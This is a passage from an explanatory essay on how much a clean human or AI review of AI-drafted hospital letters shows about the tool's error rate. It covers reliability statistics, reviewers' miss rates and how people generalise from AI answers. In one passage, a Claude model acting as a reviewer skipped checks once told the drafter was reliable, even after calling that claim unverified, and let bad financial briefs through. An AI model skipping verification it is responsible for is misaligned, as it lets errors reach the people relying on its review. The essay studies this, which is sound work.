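The count also overstates the evidence when outputs share a source, because each one already tells the reviewer something about the others. Suppose the hospital has many wards, each with its own template and its own clerk entering the medicines, and the doctor reads ten letters from each of six wards. If letters from the same ward have a correlation ρ of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per ward. Her 60 letters are then worth about 32 unrelated ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model,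 in which each source has its own error rate. For these numbers, such a model gives a bound of about 7%, compared with 4.9% for 60 unrelated letters.

For the same reason, a letter with forty correct statements counts as one clean review, not forty. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) assume that whole documents are exchangeable and let the words within each depend on one another in any way. They warn that treating parts of a document as separate cases would need its own justification. Published test results can be unclear about this. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so, as Kaur notes, readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

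### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few doctors could put a probability on every possible error rate, and a convenient prior such as Laplace's may commit them to beliefs they don't hold. Software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem, at first for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. The assessor states only what they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The assessor then finds which of all the priors that fit this statement gives the worst result after the observed record, and reports that result.

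At first, most of the estimated risk comes from the part of the prior that the assessor can't vouch for. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a newly certified type of airliner. If 90% of such types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but 10% have one on one flight in a hundred, a passenger with no other information faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. The risk falls as the new type flies without accidents, because a bad type would probably have had one by then.

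*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the worst case for the next output. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that the letter tool's error rate is at most 1%, but has no idea how high the rate could be otherwise. Before any review, the worst prior that fits is a 10% chance that the tool is always wrong and a 90% chance that its error rate is exactly 1%. The next letter is then wrong with probability 10.9%. One clean letter rules out a tool that is always wrong, and the worst case falls to 3.6%. After ten clean letters, it is 1.4%.

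The first clean review matters a great deal here because it rules out the most extreme possibility. But these figures depend on the hospital's initial 90%, and are meaningless without a good reason for that number. The worst case also cannot fall below 1%, however many clean letters the doctor reads, because the hospital has made no claim about lower rates. It could fall further only if the hospital claimed more, for instance that the tool might be entirely free of faults.

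Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start from such a claim. They ask how sure someone must be beforehand that a system never fails for a clean record to make them 95% confident that it won't fail during a given period of future use.

| Future use compared with the clean record | Prior confidence needed that the system never fails |
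|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| As much again | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| Ten times as much | 93% |
| A hundred times as much | 95% |

To go from one clean letter to a thousand unread ones, the hospital would have to be about 95% sure in advance that the tool never makes a mistake, so the review would add practically nothing. Bishop and colleagues say their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". Even a thousand clean letters would justify trusting a thousand more only if the hospital had been 82% sure beforehand, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a language model. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence of this kind in driverless cars on public roads either. They also point out that expensive, carefully tested software has sometimes failed badly, as with the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain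 to destroy the rocket.

They propose starting small and expanding use as the clean record grows. At 92% prior confidence, each clean stretch justifies five times as much further use. This can work for cars because people notice crashes. A hospital can't add unread letters to its clean record, because nobody knows whether they contain errors. The reviews it does count must also be right, since both the 2011 method and the simple bound assume the reviewer never misses an error.

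The method can reduce the amount of testing if the prior is strong enough. By the classical calculation, a driverless car must go 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than the average American driver. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver. Without such a prior, a cautious assessment requires more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. Laplace's uniform prior requires 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, the number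 rises to 46,861.

Salako and Muhammad also deal with the habit of restarting the count after fixing a fault. It is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the even prior, a single failure then raises the total from 4,602 runs to 9,229. They also stress that the worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The hospital therefore can't compound the 1.4% for the next letter over a thousand letters. It has to work out the worst case for the thousand separately.

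These calculations assume that outputs are independent once the error rate is fixed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption for language models and excludes agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones through memory or tools. If the assessor doubts independence, more clean results may not help at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that they can even lower confidence, unless the assessor has other evidence against the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. On the ward, one such explanation would be that the letters all came from the same few easy cases.

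Evidence from before a change can still raise confidence, but only up to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure under new conditions, which contain fewer adverse situations than the old ones. With 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions added, confidence that the car meets its reliability target rises from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More clean scenarios from the old conditions make almost no difference, because the assessor's prior beliefs, including how the new conditions compare with the old, limit how much this evidence can raise confidence.

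## How far the reviewer's verdict can be trusted

These calculations assume that the doctor finds every error in the letters she reads. If she misses one, the bad letter counts as a clean review. Suppose she catches a share s of the bad letters. At an error rate of r, she then rejects a letter with probability s × r, so a run of clean reviews gives an upper bound on s × r, which she has to divide by s to get a bound on r. After 59 clean reviews, the bound on r is about 5% if she catches every bad letter and about 10% if she catches half.

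| Share of bad letters caught (s) | Bound after 59 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 90% | 5.5% | 66 |
| 50% | 10% | 119 |
| 25% | 20% | 239 |

If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, a single clean review puts no upper limit on the tool's error rate, because a tool that got every letter wrong would still pass half the time. The conservative estimate also gets worse. For the hospital that started out 90% confident, the worst-case risk of an error in the next letter after one clean review is 6.2%, compared with 3.6% if the reviewer catches every error. Even the letters she has passed may be wrong. If 20% of drafts contain an error, so do 11% of the drafts she passes.

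The share of errors she catches also depends on the kind of error. She might spot nine wrong doses in ten but only one missing medicine in four. Dividing by her average catch rate works only if the letters contain the different kinds of error in the same proportions as the sample used to measure that average. If she never notices a certain kind of error, no number of clean reviews can show that it is rare.

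### How many errors people catch

Some of the lowest measured rates of catching errors come from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and did about equally badly on omissions and objective errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

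*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closest to the ward's situation. Six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it and the least experienced left it in. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one error. The audit also found six omissions, though some may not have mattered much, because the same physicians left out the same item 21 times out of 36 when they wrote those notes by hand.

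In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions said that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, yet participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while how often people used AI agents made no difference. When participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. The time they took was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. A hospital would therefore learn more from how long the doctor spent on a letter than from how sure she feels.

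Some reviewers do much better. According to the review article *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched X-ray and scan reports for planted errors. They logged an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted ones, and three errors in 32 readings of reports with none. These counts are close to the number planted, though they don't prove that the radiologists found the planted errors. The radiologists may have done better partly because they only had to find errors, while the programmers also had a program to finish.

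### Rare errors and trusted tools

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the images showed them, and a smaller share when they were more common. Majority voting slightly raised the miss rate in the 10% case, because a majority is even more likely to be wrong when most individuals are wrong. Checking letters is a different task from sorting cell images, but if the tool gets 2% of letters wrong, the doctor would probably catch a smaller share of the bad letters in her ordinary work than in a test where half the letters had errors.

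The reviewer may also come to trust the tool and go along with its recommendations instead of looking for evidence and judging it herself, a tendency called automation bias. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their experiment, people caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of eleven when they had done one task with correct code in between. Those eleven cases came from only six people, though the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

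Seeing a model's answer doesn't necessarily help people notice that it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose on the 46 questions the model had got right, but didn't improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong.

In October 2026, Lijo tested the effect of trust on reviewers that were AI models, not people. A Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures against company filings, which it could look up one line at a time. Its instructions said that a lookup took three minutes and that letting a wrong figure through would waste ten hours. Of the 40 drafts, 30% had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked every time and let no wrong figure through. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was 3%, it looked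 nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let through nine of the twelve bad drafts, or 22.5% of all the briefs. On the same drafts, s therefore fell from 100% to 25%.

The reviewer mostly based its decisions on the times given in its instructions. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes, while looking up all nine figures takes 27. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. Lijo also told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% error rate unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong.

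If people respond in a similar way, the doctor will expect fewer errors after each clean letter and check the next one less carefully. Her fifty-ninth verdict may then be worth much less than her first, even though the formula counts them equally.

### When reviewers disagree

Sometimes it isn't clear whether there was an error for the reviewer to miss. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately judged the same lists of possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. If any missing fact made a letter unacceptable, nearly every letter would fail, so the hospital has to specify in its standard which omissions matter.

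Doctors also disagree about which errors count. Every error planted in *RadMatch* was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's warnings were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite a case in which using a different criterion for the same AI checker lowered the measured error rate on the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

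Doctors also vary in how much they change AI drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of this variation is surely a matter of style, but "a doctor has reviewed it" could describe very different amounts of work.

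### Standards that form during grading

A single reviewer's standard can change while she works. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade the output of a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading was also how they found out what their criteria were.

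On the ward, the doctor might pass twenty letters and then read one that says a heart drug was stopped without saying why. She realises a family doctor might restart it, and from then on she rejects letters that give no reason. If she passes the next 39, she has passed 59 letters, but only 39 of them by her present standard. The bound for missing reasons is therefore 7.4%, even if she never overlooks one. She can fix this by rereading the first twenty. If she has become more lenient, she should reread the letters she rejected too.

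Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. A new model version can therefore change the doctor's standard as well as the letters. Later work suggests that some of the apparent change is noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 where 1 is perfect. But the average rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, and the researchers gave criteria such as originality and feasibility about the same weight as before. A doctor should find it easier to judge whether a letter agrees with the patient's record than whether a research idea is promising, but judging whether an omission matters is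 probably no easier.

### What helps reviewers catch more

Making drafts easier to check should help reviewers catch errors. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks only as much as is worthwhile, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the share of work that goes out wrong. Making the tool more accurate speeds up the work but doesn't lower that share, until the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo has not tested these predictions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who said they wanted AI-written changes to come with a limited scope, a rationale and evidence of testing, but it didn't measure whether they caught more errors when changes met those requests.

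The obvious step for the ward is to link each statement in a letter to its source in the record. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that such links help with false statements but not with omissions, and that the only complete remedy for omissions is to read the whole record. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same argument about legal drafts. This is a serious gap. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

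A checklist made from the record may do better. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers rarely noticed omissions when asked whether anything was missing. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete notes. When the checker first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, those figures were 24.6% and 2.7%. The doctor could likewise list the medicines and appointments before she opens the draft, but Fox and colleagues tested only AI models. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians covered more of the true omissions when software marked possible ones for them, though three clinicians are far too few to settle the matter.

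A second reviewer can also help if the two don't miss the same errors. If one objection is enough to reject a letter, two doctors who each independently catch half the errors would together catch 75%, but they would also reject more good letters. In *OmitEHR*, two clinicians together confirmed about a third more omissions than one did on average, but they were judging a ready-made list, not finding the omissions themselves. The second doctor should work without seeing the first one's verdict, since it could influence her as a stated error rate influenced Lijo's reviewers. That influence is a reason to expect blind reviews to work better, but a trial in which doctors reviewed letters both ways would be much stronger evidence.

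AI models could supply cheap second readings. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have caught more by objecting more often. Older results are less favourable. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), most of the 14 models tested accepted over 96% of good outputs but recognised less than 25% of bad ones. AI reviews also don't always help people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

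Planted errors can keep reviewers alert. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the cell images had known answers, and people learned at once whether they had labelled those correctly. Among the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the known images were cancerous than when only 20% were, but they also raised more false alarms. Pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Asking for probabilities instead, and correcting the pooled answers against the known images, reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Nobody in this experiment was checking AI drafts. The steep drop that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a single correct task also suggests that a ward might have to plant errors often.

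Planted errors also let the hospital measure s. Suppose it hides 40 faulty letters among the doctor's ordinary ones, and she catches 20. Her true catch rate could be as low as 36%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. If she found no errors in her 59 ordinary letters, the cautious upper bound on the error rate is then about 14%, and the confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, but Lijo warns that they can be easier to find. Omissions are also hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

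## How people generalise from one AI answer

A doctor who has read one good letter starts to expect more good letters without doing any calculation. How strongly she expects them depends largely on how uniform she thinks the letters are. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, studied this with 46 psychology students, most of whom had never taken a statistics course. The students imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island, where they came across one, three or twenty examples of an invented bird (the shreeble), tribe (the Barratos) or element (floridium). All the examples had the same property, and the students estimated what percentage of the others on the island would have it too.

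After one sample of floridium burned with a green flame, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium would. They generalised just as readily from one tribesman's skin colour. But their estimates were lower even after twenty blue shreebles or twenty obese tribesmen. The reasons they gave explain the difference.

| Property | Students who called it uniform | Their average estimate | Students who said it varies | Their average estimate |
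|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

So people ask roughly the question that Norton recommends, about how much things of this kind vary, but they may not answer it correctly. The students had learned at school that elements are uniform, but they were just as sure about the skin colour of the Barratos, whom they knew nothing about. A doctor who thinks of the letter tool as a single program may likewise assume that its letters are as uniform as samples of floridium. She would be right to generalise about an allergy section that is missing because of the instructions, but wrong to generalise about the doses.

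Knowing a group well makes people more cautious about generalising from one member. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched one student make a choice, such as between rock and classical music, and then guessed what a hundred others had chosen. They generalised more from that one student if they believed he came from the other university. The ward doctor knows how much her patients differ, but she has seen few of the tool's letters, so she may well underestimate how much the letters differ.

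People can also trust a random sample less than a casual one, even though the random one is better evidence. In another experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, students advised a school-leaver whose friends preferred one college but who had enjoyed a one-day visit to another. When he had simply visited, 74% told him to go with his own impression, compared with 56% when he had picked what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil on a list. The random choice made his visit more representative, but it also reminded people that he had seen only a small sample. When students compared the two kinds of visit directly, they generally rated the random one as better evidence. A hospital that reports checking one letter drawn at random may therefore inspire less confidence than a doctor who says she looked at a letter and it was fine.

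### Expectations about language models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer by a language model to another. They define the human generalisation function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered a different one. They write it as

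b(x | x′, f)

where f is the model, x′ is the question whose answer the person has seen, and x is the new question.

Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which included law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated later rounds on pairs likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen.

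People reacted more to errors than to successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference may be reasonable, because someone who is already fairly confident has more room to lower their estimate than to raise it.

If the order of the results carries no information, letting it affect trust is harder to defend. In an experiment reported in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched a classifier label 14 images with at most one mistake. Their trust depended on how serious the mistake was and when it came. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust simply by making a demonstration end well.

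Vafa and colleagues also compared people's expectations with the answers of eight real models. A model scored well if people correctly predicted which questions it would get right and which it would get wrong. Wrong answers counted for more when a user would want to be surer before relying on the model. For a user who would rely on it whenever a right answer seemed more than 50% likely, right and wrong answers counted equally. For a user who required 99%, each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one.

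GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold it came last with 0.379, behind much weaker models, the best of which scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The ranking at 99% rests on small differences, and it uses beliefs predicted by the small language model rather than fresh answers from people. The level of the scores is more informative than the ranking. At this threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it went on to get wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that they gave it a better than 60% chance of getting those questions right, and this was true for all eight models. GPT-4's lead at 50% is probably due in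 large part to its accuracy, because people who tend to expect right answers will be right more often about a model that gives more of them.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Current models answer far more of these questions correctly, so we can infer little about them from the ranking. But they may well still surprise people in the way Vafa and colleagues found with Meta's Llama-2. It correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, which raised people's expectations for an almost identically worded problem, but it got that problem wrong.

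### Judging AI by what people find hard

If a student solves a difficult equation, a teacher can reasonably assume that the student can add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it may not hold. They call this human projection.

ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of a set of 414 school mathematics problems. Its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people, measured by the share of adults who got each one wrong. But the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

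Participants then saw the model succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success raised the prediction more when the problem was harder, by a further 1.6 points for every ten additional adults in a hundred who got it wrong. In this part, about 80 more adults in a hundred got the hard problems wrong than the easy ones, so a success on a hard problem raised the prediction by roughly 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure lowered the prediction more when the problem was easier, but the effect of difficulty was less than half as large, at 0.8 points for every ten adults.

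The doctor might review a letter about a man with kidney failure who spent three weeks in hospital and went home on eleven medicines. If the letter is excellent, she may conclude that the tool can also write a simpler one about a broken wrist. That inference would be fair if a junior doctor had written the first letter, but for the tool she needs some other reason to think that what makes a letter hard for a doctor also makes it hard for a language model.

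Dreyfuss and Raux next tested whether projection persists with experience. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI system only for the hard problems. At the end, each participant chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

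When the AI system had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of the 59 participants gave it both kinds of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15% of 58 participants gave it both kinds, and 73% chose the best policy. An earlier, larger sample showed the same drop in the share who gave it everything, but no rise in the share who chose the best policy. Giving the AI system all twenty problems would yield about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy, so participants had little reason to think hard about the choice.

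Projection can also make people give up on a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that matches parenting questions to human-vetted answers. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were understandable misreadings of the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as a reply about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

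After the strange errors, 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, Dewey, instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the understandable errors. Over the next three weeks, only about six people in the first group (1.3%) and fifteen in the second (3.3%) used Dewey, so the choice of link is the firmer result. Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, so an odd error was a poor reason to avoid it. A ward might similarly abandon a good letter tool over one bizarre sentence that any reader would notice, and keep a worse one whose errors look like a tired doctor's.

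### Conflicting evidence

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Everyone then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

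More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams, where they averaged 23 cents, and failures on complex ones, where they averaged 25. The experiment can't exclude a real difference of two or three cents, about as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. Still, it doesn't support the idea that failures on easy tasks especially reduce reliance.

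The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a single result before they revised their predictions. Anthis and colleagues showed ten, and compared people who had seen the same number of errors. A tool that fails only on the three simplest diagrams has succeeded on all the complex ones, so someone who judges it as they would judge a person should mark it down for the easy failures but up for the hard successes. In the Rasch model, a standard model of exam performance, these adjustments cancel exactly. Two students who each get seven of the same ten questions right have the same estimated ability, whichever three they missed. People could therefore project human difficulty onto the tool and still bid the same amount.

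The result also depended on what the researchers measured. Participants in the diagram experiment also rated how much AI in general helps them, before and after. These ratings depended on which diagrams the tool had failed on, even though the bids didn't. People may form a worse opinion of a tool without wanting to pay noticeably less for it.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can see what it is. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people don't trust them less for it. In the experiment, the diagrams came in order of complexity, so the pattern was easy to see. Only people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after errors on simple diagrams, and only when they had seen five. The researchers found this while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

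The ward doctor has seen only one letter, so she cannot see a pattern, much like the people who saw a single mathematics problem. Ten letters of varying difficulty would give her a better chance of noticing where the tool fails.

Even ten results for one kind of task may mislead people about another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three kinds of task in random order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten tasks of each kind. After each task, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

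Participants carried their impression of the assistant over from one kind of task to the next. If someone's last estimate for one kind of task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next kind was three to four points higher. Once the researchers accounted for this impression, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier tasks made no further difference.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict. If one model does several kinds of work, its performance on one can be evidence about the others. A hospital that knew its tool wrote excellent discharge letters could reasonably expect somewhat better referrals from it than from an unknown tool. Carrying over a third of the difference might be too much or too little, and the hospital would have to check some referrals to find out. In the experiment, accuracy on one task was no evidence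 about accuracy on another, because the researchers had set each separately, but the participants didn't know that.

Within each kind of task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The standard was Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combined with what each person had said beforehand about how one right or wrong answer would affect them. The students were less cautious, going to 100% after one piece of floridium, but only where they believed that all the samples were alike. Most of Biswas's participants saw the assistant get some tasks right and others wrong, so they could not believe that its answers were all alike.

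These findings also differ from the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which seeing one answer usually didn't change what people expected on an unrelated question. Ten results are more persuasive than one, and using the same assistant throughout may have encouraged participants to form a general opinion of it.

### Teaching people where a model fails

If people generalise badly because they don't know a model's weak spots, telling them might help. An earlier attempt with a language model did not improve people's accuracy on test questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, think that accuracy was partly the wrong measure, because a person may know that the model will probably fail on a question and still be unable to answer it without help. When they instead measured how well people predicted the model's failures,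 teaching had a positive effect.

The approach only works if the errors fall into patterns that people can learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model gets at least one problem in three wrong. They found five for GPT-3.5, together accounting for 38% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11%. Someone who had learned that one pattern would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The ward could tell its doctors that the tool struggles with scanned records, but as tools improve, a short list of weaknesses may cover a smaller share of the remaining errors.

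### How approval changes the work

People's expectations also affect which tasks they give an AI system. Biswas and colleagues found that participants handed over more tasks when they believed the assistant was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in their own ability. A favourable review can therefore lead people to use an assistant for work the review didn't cover.

Vafa and colleagues show with an example how this can make a better model do worse. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. A second gets all of those right too, along with every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all of mathematics. If the user gives the second model equal numbers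 of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model makes no mistakes.

The user's conclusion is natural, because students learn single-variable calculus first, and anyone who has mastered multivariable calculus can do it. The problem extends beyond this unusual pair of models. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, users can choose questions in a way that makes the better model perform worse.

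Suppose the ward's tool gets 1% of routine surgical letters wrong and 8% of letters for patients with kidney failure. At first it drafts 950 routine letters and 50 kidney letters a month, and about 14 of them are wrong. The doctor reviews one at random, finds it correct and tells her colleagues. The kidney specialists then start using the tool too, so it now drafts 450 kidney letters a month and still 950 routine ones. About 46 letters a month are now wrong, and the error rate has risen from 1.4% to 3.3%, even though the tool is no worse at either kind of letter and the doctor's verdict was right. The review itself caused this distribution shift, and choosing the letter at random could not have prevented it.

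People would eventually correct a mistaken belief if they saw the results. In the experiment with the easy and hard problems, participants learned the outcome of every choice, and more than half ended up using the AI system only where it was better. A hospital that sends letters unread gets hardly any such feedback, so it can go on trusting the system too much. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that someone who has stopped using an AI system gets no new evidence about it, so even a very pessimistic belief can last indefinitely. A ward that drops the tool after one strange letter will never find out that the next five hundred would have been fine.

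None of these studies followed an organisation after it had approved a tool, so how quickly use widens in practice is still unknown. Limiting an approval to stated kinds of letter guards against obvious extensions of use, but gradual ones are harder to catch. If doctors on the same ward start using the tool for more of their difficult patients, nobody makes a decision that would prompt anyone to check what the approval covers.

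## Why the same system gives different results on repeat

Even if a ward uses its letter tool only for the letters that an approval covers, the tool may draft different letters from the same record. Suppose a doctor finds Monday's letter correct, but a clerk deletes it by mistake and has the tool draft it again. The record, the model and the instructions are the same, yet the second letter may contain an error that the first did not. The doctor's verdict applies only to the text she read, so the hospital should send that text and not a fresh draft. How much the hospital can learn about the tool from her verdict depends partly on how much the tool's drafts of a single record vary.

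### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, one of the sampling settings. Suppose the model is describing what the ward did with a heart drug, and only two words are in play: "paused" with a score of 2 and "stopped" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the letter will say "stopped" 12% of the time. At 0.5, it will say so 1.8% of the time. The word matters, because a family doctor may restart a drug that the ward only paused.

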